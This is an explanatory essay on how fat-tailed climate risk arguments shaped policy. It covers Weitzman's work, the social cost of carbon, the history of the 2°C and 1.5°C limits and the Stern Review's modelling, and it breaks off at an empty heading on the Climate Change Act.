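# How fat-tail arguments fared in climate policy, and what that suggests for warnings about catastrophic AI risk

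## What a fat-tail argument is, and what would count as influence on policy

Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas warms the Earth. Scientists have a fair idea of how much warming to expect, but they cannot rule out a great deal more. Economic advice to governments has mostly started from the expected amount. Since the 1970s, some economists and scientists have argued that it should start from the small chance of catastrophe instead, much as a householder buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. The *fat-tail* version of this argument adds that the probability of extreme outcomes falls so slowly as they become more extreme that they can dominate the average. Officials have quoted the argument in reports, worked it into carbon prices and given it as a reason for temperature limits, but it is often hard to tell whether any government acted differently as a result. People who warn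 that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe now reason in a similar way, so the argument's influence on climate policy matters outside that field too.

### From warming to money

Economists who try to price climate risk start with *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The full warming takes centuries because the oceans warm slowly. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, put the likely range at 2 to 4.5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, and did not rule out values well above 4.5°C. It has since narrowed the range.

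A *damage function* turns a level of warming into an economic loss, usually a share of world output. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman tabulated the best-known one, in which the loss grows at first with the square of warming. It is 1% of output at 2°C, 4% at 4°C and 19% at 10°C. Weitzman did not believe the last figure. He cited a study estimating that at 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, heat alone could kill a person in about six hours. He also noted that the function's creator never meant it to be used for such extreme warming.

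The function comes from DICE, an *integrated assessment model* by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Such models combine the economy, emissions, warming and damages in one calculation. PAGE and FUND are the other well-known ones. An economist can run the model once, run it again with one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and add up the difference in damage over all later years. The result is the *social cost of carbon*. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) defines it as the money value of the net harm to society from emitting a tonne of the gas in a given year. The agency concedes that any harm its analysts cannot model is counted as zero, so its estimates are probably too low.

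Most of the harm lies far in the future, so its estimated present value depends heavily on the *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which economists mark down future losses. The economist R. David Simpson calculates in *How Do We Price an Unknowable Risk?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) that a loss of $100 a century from now counts as $24.90 today at a rate of 1.4%, $8.46 at 2.5%, and about 76 cents at 5%.

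*Risk aversion*, written η (eta), measures how strongly people prefer a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average. If a coin toss would leave a person with an income of either $50,000 or $100,000, the average is $75,000, but someone with an η of 2 would accept a guaranteed $66,700 instead. The higher η is, the more the worst outcomes weigh in the total.

### Two tails

Suppose two analysts both put median warming at 3°C and the chance of more than 4.5°C at 16%. They disagree only about how that 16% is spread across temperatures above 4.5°C.

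One analyst uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C. A warming of 9°C is then four standard deviations above the median, and the chance of exceeding it is about 0.003%, or one in 32,000. The other analyst uses a power law with an exponent of 3, so the chance of exceeding any temperature T above 4.5°C is 0.16 × (4.5/T)³. At 9°C that is 0.16 × 1/8, or 2%. The second probability is about 600 times the first, and no evidence about ordinary amounts of warming would show which analyst is right.

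If damage grows with the cube of warming, twice the warming does eight times the harm. Under the power law, the chance of reaching twice the warming is one-eighth as large. These factors cancel, so each doubling of warming adds the same amount to expected damage, which is the average damage over all outcomes, weighted by probability. In symbols, the probability density is proportional to 1/T⁴ and damage to T³, so their product is proportional to 1/T, whose integral from any T to 2T is ln 2. Because the doublings can continue forever, expected damage grows without limit.

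| Band of warming | Chance of exceeding the lower figure, normal | Same, power law | Added to expected damage, normal | Same, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 to 9°C | 16% | 16% | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| 9 to 18°C | 0.003% | 2% | 0.001 | 1.12 |
| 18 to 36°C | practically nil | 0.25% | practically nil | 1.12 |

The last two columns are in multiples of the damage from 3°C of warming. The table is an illustration, not a climate estimate. The Earth receives a finite amount of sunlight, so its temperature has a ceiling, and losses cannot exceed 100% of output.

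Still, the shape of the example is close to one of Weitzman's. He fixed both of his curves at a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C, and found a 1.4% chance of exceeding 10°C with the fat tail against seven in ten million with the thin one. His lecture slides of the same year, *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), give the formula for the fat-tailed curve, and its exponent works out at just under 3. Weitzman wrote that putting probabilities on sensitivities above 4.5°C was "little more than conjectural speculation". His purpose was to show how much the results depend on the choice of curve, which modellers make almost casually.

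A tail is usually called thin if probabilities fall exponentially or faster, as in the normal distribution, and fat if they fall only as a power of the outcome's size. Some distributions, such as the log-normal, are in between. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, calls these heavy-tailed and sets them aside. A long tail is not necessarily fat. When the EPA reports that its estimates of carbon damage have "long right tails", it is describing how far the results stretch, not how fast the probabilities fall.

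A fat tail alone also does not make the total grow without limit. Weitzman described a race between falling probability and rising damage. If damage grew with the square of warming in the example above, each doubling would add half as much as the one before, and the whole tail would add only about 1.1 times the damage at 3°C. Conte and Kelly give the general rule that if the tail has exponent k, the average of any quantity that grows with the k-th power or faster is infinite. They also cite work that puts the exponent for climate sensitivity at 2, which would make average damage infinite even if damage grew only with the square of warming.

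Feedbacks are one reason the tail might be fat. For example, warming melts ice, which exposes a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight and warms the Earth further. If feedbacks return a fraction f of any warming as additional warming, doubling carbon dioxide eventually produces about 1.2°C divided by (1 − f), where 1.2°C is roughly the warming without feedbacks. An f of 0.6 gives 3°C, 0.7 gives 4°C, 0.8 gives 6°C and 0.9 gives 12°C. Equal steps in f produce larger and larger steps in temperature, so modest, thin-tailed uncertainty about feedbacks becomes fat-tailed uncertainty about warming. Conte and Kelly trace this reasoning to the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker.

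Weitzman argued that analysts have to estimate the probabilities of extreme outcomes from a record that contains no comparable events, and that averaging over their uncertainty about those probabilities makes the tail fatter.

Neither answer is a measurement. Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the tails of the published distributions of climate sensitivity decline as a power or exponentially. A thin-tailed distribution with a wide spread can have the same high percentiles as a fat-tailed one. They found nothing in the data that contradicts Weitzman. There is almost no evidence about the distribution that matters most, that of economic losses, because no economy has been through 7°C of warming.

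### Putting the tail in the sum, or setting a limit

A government that takes such a tail seriously can include it in a cost-benefit analysis, which the glossary in the IPCC's *Annex I* (2022) defines as a comparison of all the monetised good and bad effects of an action. Officials multiply losses by their probabilities, derive a value per tonne of carbon, and favour the measures that cut emissions for less than that value. Including the tail raises the value. In 2023, for example, the EPA's analysts ran their models many times with varying assumptions, averaged the results with the extreme ones included, and added an allowance for risk aversion.

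The procedure works as long as the average exists. The average does not exist in the cubed-damage example, so the answer depends on the highest temperature the analyst includes. Expected damage from the tail is 1.1 times the damage at 3°C if the analyst stops at 9°C, 2.2 times at 18°C, and 3.4 times at 36°C. An obvious fix is to cap the loss at 100% of output. If 3°C of warming costs 1% of output, damage reaches the cap at about 14°C. Expected damage from the tail is then finite, at 2.4% of output, compared with 0.9% under the normal curve.

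Risk aversion can undo the repair, because an extra dollar becomes almost infinitely valuable to people who have almost nothing. Weitzman (2009) uses roughly this reasoning in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* to derive the *dismal theorem*, which holds that, on certain assumptions, the expected loss from climate change has no bound. Nordhaus (2010) thought those assumptions held only in limited conditions, but agreed that where they do hold, economists cannot use cost-benefit analysis.

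The other approach is for a government or group of governments to set a limit on warming or on greenhouse gas concentrations, and for economists to look for the cheapest way to stay under it. The IPCC calls this cost-effectiveness analysis. The tail is then a reason for choosing the limit, and nobody has to put a price on 10°C of warming.

Weitzman's figures suggest how much a ceiling on greenhouse gases might reduce the risk of extreme warming. With his fat-tailed curve, the chance of at least 10°C of eventual warming is 3.2% if concentrations level off at the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide (the pre-industrial level was 280), and 0.83% if they level off at 500. With the thin-tailed curve, the chance falls from 0.1% to practically nothing. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, Weitzman treated concentration targets as insurance whose value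 depends on the tail.

A limit does not include a figure for how much it is worth paying to stay below it. Its defenders must also explain why it is set at one number and not a slightly higher one. A limit can also fail publicly. By October 2026, a temporary breach of the 1.5°C limit had become "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's climate policy newsletter, *DeBriefed 23 October 2026*.

Governments can combine the two. Simpson describes a proposal by the economists Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz to start from a temperature or concentration goal and derive the carbon value from the cost of reaching it. Officials can then use this value in their appraisals, but it is based on the limit, not on an estimate of damage.

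### Four levels of influence

An argument can feature prominently in official documents without changing anything else. Four levels of influence help separate such cases, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

1. *Officials mention the argument in an official text.* The passage itself is the evidence. A report that warns of catastrophe in its introduction and leaves it out of its calculations stops at this level.
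2. *The argument changes an official number or official wording.* The evidence is a comparison of the text before and after, together with some document that ties the difference to the tail. In 2021 the US government's central carbon value was $51 a ton, and beside it stood a value of $152 that assumed more extreme warming. The $152 exists because of the tail. A rise in the central value is harder to read, since officials may have changed the discount rate or the damage function at the same time.
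3. *The argument changes a decision.* This takes evidence of what the government would have done otherwise.
4. *The change survives a change of government.* The evidence is that the number, rule or law still applies after people who opposed it have taken office.

*Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (Hahn and Ritz, 2015) is a good model for judging influence on decisions. Hahn and Ritz recalculated the net benefits of 53 US regulatory policies from 2008 to 2013 with the carbon value left out. The value was in wide official use, and cuts in carbon dioxide made up about 14% of net benefits on average. Yet leaving it out did not change the result for any policy, since 50 had benefits above their costs with or without it and the other three fell short either way.

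Hahn and Ritz then asked whether the carbon value had affected the choice among alternatives. For 43 policies, the agencies had published figures for at least one option they rejected. In 12 of these, or 28%, counting carbon changed which option ranked first. Regulators chose the top option 58% of the time and any given other option about 11% of the time, so ranking first raised an option's chances by about 47 percentage points. Multiplying 47% by 28% suggests that the carbon value changed about 13% of decisions, or one in eight. Hahn and Ritz called this estimate crude, and another model they tried gave a smaller effect. They also searched the agencies' documents for any passage that treated carbon benefits as decisive and found none. Their test covered the whole carbon value, and the tail accounts for only part of it, so the tail presumably changed fewer decisions.

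The US carbon value also shows why a policy's survival needs its own level. The first Trump administration nominally kept the value but counted only harm to Americans, which left out more than 95% of the world's population. A month after Joe Biden took office in 2021, his administration restored it to $51. Rules can also be reversed. In September 2026, Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the EPA was about to rescind its carbon standards for fossil-fuel power plants.

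Hahn and Ritz could run their test because a carbon value is a number that an outsider can remove from a spreadsheet. Temperature limits and climate laws can't be tested this way, so the evidence has to come from the reasons that ministers and negotiators gave at the time, from earlier drafts, and from whether the same people would have backed the measure for its co-benefits, such as cleaner air or new jobs. Supporters of a law usually give several reasons at once, and a speech that mentions catastrophe alongside four other reasons is weak evidence that catastrophe was the deciding one.

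## The 2°C and 1.5°C limits as precaution, 1975 to 2026

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries aim to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Neither figure was derived from a cost-benefit analysis. It is less clear whether fear of catastrophe produced them, because over forty years advocates of a limit also appealed to the range of past climates, to the harm that poor and low-lying countries could expect even without a catastrophe, and to what negotiators would sign.

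### A rough guess and a warning about surprises

The idea of a ceiling at about this level goes back to the economist Nordhaus (1975). In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?*, he wanted to know what it would cost to keep carbon dioxide below some limit, but he knew of no attempt to propose one, so he improvised. He reasoned that the Earth's temperature had varied by about 5°C between climates and was already near the top of that range, so another 2 or 3°C would take it outside anything observed for several hundred thousand years. He settled on a doubling of carbon dioxide as a reasonable ceiling, since scientists then expected a doubling to cause between 0.6 and 2.4°C of warming.

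Nordhaus did not base his ceiling on a tail argument, although he knew of one. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko had predicted that a 50% rise in carbon dioxide would eventually melt the ice on land and raise the seas by up to 80 metres. Because the melting would take about 5,000 years, Nordhaus thought the possibility should "probably be heavily discounted". He was also reassured by the thought that people could later remove carbon dioxide from the air if he had underestimated the danger. In his model, the cheapest way to stay under the ceiling needed no emissions cuts until around 2020. He called his standards "rough guesses" and was not certain that he had even judged the right direction. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) traces the target to rules of thumb of this sort.

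Scientists reached a similar figure by different reasoning in the late 1980s. After a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, two UN agencies and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, Oppenheimer and Petsonk's history of the treaty's objective, describes how the group began with a limit on the rate of warming of 0.1°C per decade, based on how fast forests and coastlines could adjust. Rate limits later got little attention, partly because natural variability dominates the rate of warming over short periods. The group then added a limit of 1 or 2°C on total warming. In a passage that the IPCC (2007) quotes, its experts expected "the risks of grave damage to ecosystems, and of non-linear responses" to increase rapidly beyond 2°C.

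The phrase "non-linear responses" refers to the tail risk. In the group's report, *Targets and indicators of climatic change*, editors Rijsberman and Swart (1990) warned that current estimates were simple extrapolations from a system with "numerous surprises", and said that governments should take the additional risk into account when setting targets. They attached no probability to any surprise. They saw uncertainty as a reason to review the targets periodically, not to delay acting on them.

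### How the objective got into the treaty

The Dutch government followed the group's work closely. According to Oppenheimer and Petsonk, who interviewed some of those involved, Dutch officials became convinced that disastrous climate change was plausible and concluded that governments should cap greenhouse gas concentrations at levels that would avert it. Most negotiators accepted the Dutch formulation at a ministerial conference in Noordwijk in 1989, though some secured an added line to protect economic growth. The Austrian delegation pressed for a long-term objective the following year for a more practical reason. It thought the ozone treaties should have included a measurable long-term goal for concentrations.

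Article 2 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which countries adopted in 1992, reflects both influences. It commits them to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". It also mentions ecosystems, food production and economic development, but it sets no numerical limit.

This is the clearest case in this history of a fear of catastrophe changing an official text, but the fear had much less effect on what countries had to do. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in industrial countries' emissions by 2005, a figure its participants chose for its political and economic feasibility. Oppenheimer and Petsonk conclude that negotiators set the emission targets of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol mainly in the same way, although ideas about avoiding danger had some influence.

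### Germany's window and the ministers of 1996

The German government's Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) put a number on "dangerous" in time for the convention's first conference, in Berlin. In its *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), WBGU first decided what people and nature could tolerate, then calculated which emissions would keep the climate within those bounds.

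One of their two starting principles was the preservation of Creation, which they translated into a range of temperatures. In the recent geological past, the global average had varied from 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the Eemian, the warm period before it. They expected drastic changes in today's ecosystems outside this range. They widened it by half a degree at each end, which put the upper bound at 16.6°C. The average in 1995 was 15.3°C, which left room for 1.3°C of further warming. If about 0.5°C of warming had already happened, as was usually estimated at the time, the upper bound was roughly 1.8°C above pre-industrial levels, or 2°C rounded.

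The other principle was to avoid unbearable costs, and unlikely disasters mattered more here. WBGU assumed that societies could bear losing at most 5% of world output. Most economists put the yearly damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1 to 2%, but they had left out droughts, floods and storms, as well as interactions with other global problems. With these included, WBGU thought it realistic to assume that warming of 0.2°C per decade would already cost the full 5%. It based its limit on the speed of warming on that assumption, and its 2°C ceiling on the geological record.

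The reasoning is precautionary because it treats the unfamiliar as dangerous without estimating how dangerous it is. It does not show that everything inside the window is safe. Boyce (2017), in *The humble economist*, notes that the sea stood about 6 metres higher than today about 125,000 years ago, during the warm period used to set the German ceiling. He also puts the temperature of that period well above the German figure. The advisers described their scenario as a thought experiment and said that they had drawn its bounds generously to avoid overstating the cuts required.

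In June 1996 the European Union's environment ministers, including Germany's Angela Merkel, became the first political body to formally support the 2°C limit, according to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*. They concluded, in a text reproduced in the European Environment Agency's *Climate Change*, that global average temperatures should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level and that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 parts per million should therefore guide efforts to cut emissions.

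A CO2 concentration of 550 ppm is hard to reconcile with a 2°C limit. It is almost double the pre-industrial 280 ppm, and with the IPCC's 2007 best estimate of climate sensitivity, 3°C, it would eventually produce about 2.9°C of warming. Warming would stay just under 2°C only if sensitivity were at the very bottom of the likely range and other greenhouse gases added no warming. At the top of the range, the same concentration gives 4.4°C, so ministers who were mainly worried about the tail would have picked a much lower concentration.

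The newspaper European Voice (1996) reported that after hours of talks the ministers backed "significant overall reductions" in emissions after 2000 but set no targets. At the same meeting they agreed on a fuel-efficiency goal for cars in 2005 but allowed the deadline to slip to 2010. EU heads of government endorsed the 2°C limit in 2005.

### Copenhagen, Cancún and the case for 1.5°C

The 2°C limit became global at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. The Copenhagen Accord called for deep cuts in emissions "so as to hold the increase in global temperature below 2 degrees Celsius", as the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) quotes it in *How Close Are We to the Two Degree Limit?* (2010). UNEP described the benefit modestly, as "a measure of assurance" that the world could avoid many climate impacts.

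By then small island states were campaigning for 1.5°C. Their case that 2°C was dangerous did not depend on a fat tail, as the argument about surprises did, because rising seas threaten low-lying islands at levels of warming that most forecasters regard as likely. WBGU had noted in 1995 that its tolerable average cost of 5% included much heavier losses in places such as Bangladesh and the island states. According to a report published by AirClim, a Swedish environmental organisation, countries agreed at Cancún in 2010 to review the global goal with a view to strengthening it to 1.5°C.

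The EU meanwhile continued to defend 2°C, with more emphasis on abrupt change than in 1996. Slides that the European Union (2013) presented in the UN talks rated the risks as "manageable" through adaptation between 1 and 2°C of warming, "significant" between 2 and 3°C, and "potentially disastrous" between 3 and 4°C. The risks between 2 and 3°C included the possible dieback of the Amazon forest and the release of carbon dioxide and methane from thawing permafrost. Feedbacks like these fatten the tail, but the EU had already adopted the 2°C limit in 1996.

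Experts in the UN's 2013–2015 review, which drew mainly on the IPCC's latest assessment at the time, concluded that it was inadequate to think of warming up to 2°C as safe. They saw several advantages in staying below 1.5°C, but also large gaps in the research on it. The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, combines "well below 2°C" with "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C, because this would "significantly reduce the risks and impacts of climate change" (quoted in Pielke, *The Two Degree Temperature Target is Arbitrary and Untethered*). The wording reads like a compromise between governments that wanted a 1.5°C limit and others that would not be bound by one.

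The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* explains that in Paris the countries also invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, so they had adopted the figure before commissioning the main study of it. Governments approved the report's summary line by line in Incheon, South Korea, and the IPCC released it on 8 October 2018, according to an information paper for EU governments by IG Science (2018). Comparisons of the two limits usually concern expected harm. The MIT Climate Portal explains that the risks of extreme heat, drought and water stress are far greater, and affect more of the Earth, at 2°C than at 1.5°C.

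Such harm increases gradually. *Limits to warming*, by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, found that damage to ecosystems rises with temperature and that there seems to be no threshold. Gradual damage is a good reason to prefer 1.5°C to 2°C, but it is an equally good reason to prefer 1.4°C to 1.5°C, so it doesn't justify any particular number. An argument for a definite limit has to rely on thresholds such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and scientists know least about where those are. For the West Antarctic ice sheet, Oppenheimer and Petsonk reported estimates of the critical local warming that ranged from about 2°C to about 10°C above 1990. One answer, which they attribute to the precautionary principle, is to base the limit on the lowest plausible value.

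### A limit without a price

Economists objected to the limits early on. Tol (2005) wrote in *Europe's long term climate target* that the EU's 2°C target rested on "rather thin arguments" and "seems unfounded", and that cost-benefit studies supported weaker targets. Boyce, an economist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who sides with the limits, compares them with the 2017 results of Nordhaus's DICE model, in which the economically optimal path reached 3.5°C in 2100 and was still climbing. The optimal carbon price was $37 a tonne in 2020 and about $104 in 2050. Holding warming to 2.5°C would have required $229 in 2020 and just over $1,000 in 2050, and Nordhaus considered a hard cap of 2°C infeasible.

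Some economists went further and denied that tail risk justifies the limits. *Climate policy targets revisited*, an article on the economics site VoxEU, cites work by David Anthoff and Richard Tol which found that rules designed to guard against the worst outcomes recommend targets similar to those from ordinary expected-value calculations. If that is right, concern about the tail is not enough on its own to justify a 2°C limit.

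Defenders of the limits reply that economists are answering a different question. Boyce distinguishes an efficiency standard, which maximises net benefits, from a safety standard, which protects people from harm. Much environmental law uses the safety standard. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires regulators to set air quality standards that protect public health, without weighing the cost of cleaner air. On this view, the people affected choose the goal, and economists work out the most cost-effective way to meet it.

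Baer (2007), in *The worth of an ice-sheet*, makes the same case using the example of Greenland. The paper criticises the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which used a cost-benefit model to argue that the tightest targets were not worth their cost. The Review's own chart showed the risk of irreversible melting in Greenland starting at about 1.5°C and becoming serious between 2 and 3°C. Yet in the model behind its cost estimates, catastrophic damage was effectively zero up to about 3°C. Baer thought that a better formula could not settle the matter, because people decide what an ice sheet is worth through a social process. In his view, someone who would spend 10% of world output to keep the chance of losing Greenland under 5% may have unusual values but has not made a mistake.

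The reply is persuasive about who should choose the goal, but weaker as a defence of 2°C in particular. Baer noted that none of the institutions that backed the limit had said how large a risk of exceeding it was acceptable. He estimated that if greenhouse gases levelled off at the equivalent of 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the chance of staying below 2°C would be no better than even, and the chance of passing 3°C would be roughly 20%. A government can call that policy consistent with 2°C while accepting that risk of passing 3°C, so the limit constrains the middle of the distribution but not the tail.

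Supporters of temperature limits and cost-benefit analysts are also closer than the DICE figures suggest. Oppenheimer and Petsonk describe cost-benefit studies that included the possible collapse of a major ocean current and supported large early cuts. Boyce cites a later analysis of damage estimates that corrected for omissions and added catastrophic risks, which lowered the optimal warming to 2.1°C or less. Part of their disagreement was therefore about whether the analyses included catastrophic risks.

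### Overshoot

As emissions rose, it became harder to argue that the limits would be met. SWP (2013), a German foreign-policy institute, observed that the chance of meeting 2°C was dwindling and that the EU had no "Plan B". Warming was about 0.5°C in the mid-1990s and 0.7°C when Baer wrote. Carbon Brief now expects a temporary breach of 1.5°C.

In a temporary breach, or *overshoot*, warming passes the limit and later falls back below it, which in practice requires taking large amounts of carbon dioxide out of the air. Nordhaus had relied on the possibility of such removal in 1975, when he wrote of "running combustion in reverse". Whether an overshoot defeats the purpose of a limit depends on which harms the limit was meant to prevent. Heatwaves should ease as temperatures fall, but if a few decades above 1.5°C set off the irreversible melting of an ice sheet, later cooling would not restore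 it. For someone worried about the tail, the height and length of an overshoot matter more than whether one occurs, and neither limit specifies them.

On the scale of influence used here, the catastrophe argument clearly reached the second level. It helped put "dangerous" into the 1992 treaty, and that wording has survived every later round of negotiation. The limits reached the third level in places. The 2°C limit underpins Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, and AirClim cites national targets that it influenced. There is little evidence that fear of unlikely catastrophes drove those decisions, since the limits also had support from the geological record, vulnerable countries and years of diplomatic habit.

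## The Stern Review and British climate policy, 2006 to 2009

While the EU was defending a limit that had no cost estimate, the British government set out to estimate what climate change would cost. In the summer of 2005, Gordon Brown, then finance minister, commissioned the economist Nicholas Stern to do this, according to *Is there now a political climate for policy change?*, a 2007 article in The Political Quarterly.

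Stern published his Review on 30 October 2006. He put the harm from unchecked emissions at 5% to 20% of the world's consumption, now and forever, and the cost of avoiding most of it at about 1% of output a year. He valued the damage from each tonne of carbon dioxide at $85. Earlier estimates in a 2005 survey by Tol averaged about $33, and the peer-reviewed ones about $12. The risk of catastrophe accounted for part of the difference, and economists argued for the next few years about how much.

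### How the model priced a catastrophe

Stern used PAGE2002, a version of the PAGE model that Chris Hope had built at Cambridge. On each run the model picks random values for 31 uncertain inputs, then calculates warming and losses in eight world regions up to 2200. A thousand runs produce a spread of possible losses to average over. A single run on best guesses would miss the cases in which several things go wrong together.

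Dietz, Hope and Patmore (2007), in *Some Economics of ‘Dangerous’ Climate Change*, explain how the model treats catastrophe. The risk is zero until warming passes a threshold between 2 and 8°C, most likely 5°C. Each further degree adds between 1 and 20 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, most likely 10, and a catastrophe costs between 5 and 20% of output, most likely 10%. Dietz and colleagues called the formula "a genuine guesstimate". With the most likely values, the Review's average warming for 2200, 7.4°C, gives a 24% chance of losing 10% of output, or an expected loss of 2.4%. The average for 2100, 3.9°C, is below the 5°C threshold and gives no risk.

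The Stern Review did not model fat tails. Its simulations capped climate sensitivity at 4.5°C and the cost of a catastrophe at 20% of output. Stern also ran a "high-climate" version, in which warming weakens natural carbon sinks and releases methane. This version added 1.2°C to average warming by 2200, but he did not estimate how likely it was to be correct.

He built up the headline range in layers:

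| What the estimate includes | Loss of consumption, baseline climate | Same, high climate |
|---|---|---|
| Market effects, such as farming and energy use | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Plus the risk of catastrophe | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| Plus harm to health and ecosystems | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Plus extra weight for losses in poor regions | | about 20% |

The risk of catastrophe accounts for more than half of the 5% at the bottom of the range. Harm to health and ecosystems adds more, about 6 percentage points in the baseline compared with 3 for catastrophe. The 20% is the roughest figure, because the model calculated welfare as if the world were a single consumer. Dietz and colleagues still listed a region-by-region calculation as future work.

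### The discount rate

Economists usually build a discount rate from two parts. *Pure time preference* marks down the future simply because it comes later. The other part, η multiplied by the growth rate of consumption per person, marks it down because people will probably be richer, so a lost dollar will hurt them less. Stern held that no generation matters less than another, so he set pure time preference at 0.1% a year, which allowed only for the chance that humanity would not survive. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, his average rate was 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%.

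Nordhaus, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta and others objected that this low rate produced the Review's conclusions. Weitzman's *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007) illustrated this with a deliberately simple example in which spending 1% of output now prevents a loss of 5% of output in a century. With Stern's values, the benefits are 4.5 times the costs. Weitzman thought most economists would accept something like 2% for time preference, 2% for growth and 2 for η, which gives a rate of 6%. At that rate, the benefits are about a tenth of the costs.

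Stern's model ended in 2200, and he assumed that the percentage loss in that year would continue forever. If η is 1, a 1% loss counts equally for rich and poor people, so growth drops out and only time preference reduces the weight of later years. Ignoring population growth, about 82% of the total weight falls after 2200 if the rate of time preference is 0.1% a year, compared with only about 5% if it is 1.5%. Most of the headline loss therefore comes from a period that the model did not simulate. The average loss is only 2.6% of output in 2100, rising to 11.3% in 2200.

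### How much came from risk

Dietz and colleagues tested how much of the result depended on the treatment of risk. They were not neutral, since Hope had built the model and Dietz had written with Stern, but they published results that helped both sides. When they set every uncertain input to its most likely value, the loss came to 3.5% of consumption. Setting each input to its average instead gave 8.0%, because several inputs had ranges that extended far above their most likely values. Averaging consumption over the full set of random draws gave 10.4%. Adding risk aversion, so that the worst outcomes counted for more, raised the loss to 11.1%.

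Taking risk into account thus added 7.6 percentage points to the loss. Raising pure time preference from 0.1% to 1.5% reduced the loss by 7.8 points, from 11.1% to 3.3%. Dietz and colleagues concluded that risk could matter as much as discounting. In their figures, risk aversion contributed only 0.7 points. Most of the rest came from replacing the most likely values with averages, which an analyst can do without any theory of catastrophe.

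The effects also depend on each other. With the higher rate of time preference, replacing best guesses with a full treatment of risk raised the loss only from 1.4% to 4.2%, even in the high-climate version. Dietz and colleagues acknowledged that distant disasters almost always matter only if the rate of time preference is low.

Dietz and colleagues found exceptions when they set two assumptions at the top of their ranges. If damage grew with the cube of warming and η was 3, the average loss was 51.9%, although the loss was below 13.8% in 95% of the runs. A few runs with very large losses accounted for most of the average, as happens with a fat tail. Even with time preference at 1.5%, the average loss was 13.1%. A higher η usually lowered the estimate because it raised the discount rate, but here that effect was outweighed by the greater aversion to disaster that a higher η also implies. The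 case for acting on the tail at an ordinary discount rate rests on assumptions like these, and Dietz and colleagues stressed that the growth of damage at high temperatures was essentially assumed.

Other economists thought Stern had understated the threat of catastrophe. In *Did the Stern Review underestimate US and global climate damages?* (2009), Ackerman, Stanton and colleagues, again including Hope, noted that the model gave catastrophe less weight than the Review's text did. Stern wrote that ice sheets might start to collapse at modest warming, but the model's most likely threshold for catastrophe was 5°C. In his runs, catastrophe accounted for only 0.3 percentage points of the 2.2% of world output lost to climate damage in 2100. This fits Baer's complaint about the same model.

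Ackerman and colleagues lowered the most likely threshold to 3°C, doubled the most likely rate at which the risk of catastrophe rose beyond that point, and made ordinary damage grow faster. They also removed the model's assumption that rich countries could adapt to nearly all the economic damage at almost no cost. Average total damage in 2100 rose to 6.4% of output, including 2.6 points from catastrophe, and the total in the bad outcomes reached 10.8%. Their inputs were also judgements, and they did not think a world without adaptation was likely, so the exercise mainly shows how much the results depend on the modeller's guesses.

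### Right for the wrong reasons

Besides criticizing the discount rate, Weitzman suspected that Stern was really motivated by a fear of disaster that the formal model could not express, and had in effect let that fear in "through the back door" by choosing a very low rate. Weitzman thought economists should instead ask directly how much insurance to buy against a small chance of ruin. He put the chance of more than 6°C of warming within a century at about 3%.

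People often quote Weitzman's verdict on the Stern Review as "right for the wrong reasons". Quiggin (2007) wrote on his blog that February that the journalist David Leonhardt had taken the phrase from Weitzman's review before it was published. In the more guarded published version, Weitzman asked in a heading whether Stern was right for the wrong reasons and left the answer to history. He did not endorse Stern's programme either. He favoured steadily tightening emissions cuts over the next decade or two while researching early warnings of disaster, and then deciding whether to make drastic cuts.

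Stern's team replied in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2007) that the critics misunderstood what a highly simplified economic model was for and paid too much attention to a small part of the Review. They had already explained in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007) that their case rested first on detailed evidence about water, sea levels and extreme weather. In the abstract of their final rejoinder, they also wrote that the critics failed to give risk and ethics due weight at the same time.

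The reply answers the charge that the whole case depends on the 1.4% discount rate, since someone can fear flooded cities without choosing a discount rate. It gives less support to the claim that strong action passes a cost-benefit test, because Stern needed the model to show that. Dietz's results suggest that Weitzman was right about the published numbers, which fall by more than two-thirds at a higher rate of time preference. The results do not show that the insurance argument would have justified the same emissions cuts, and Weitzman did not think anyone had shown that yet.

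### The Climate Change Act

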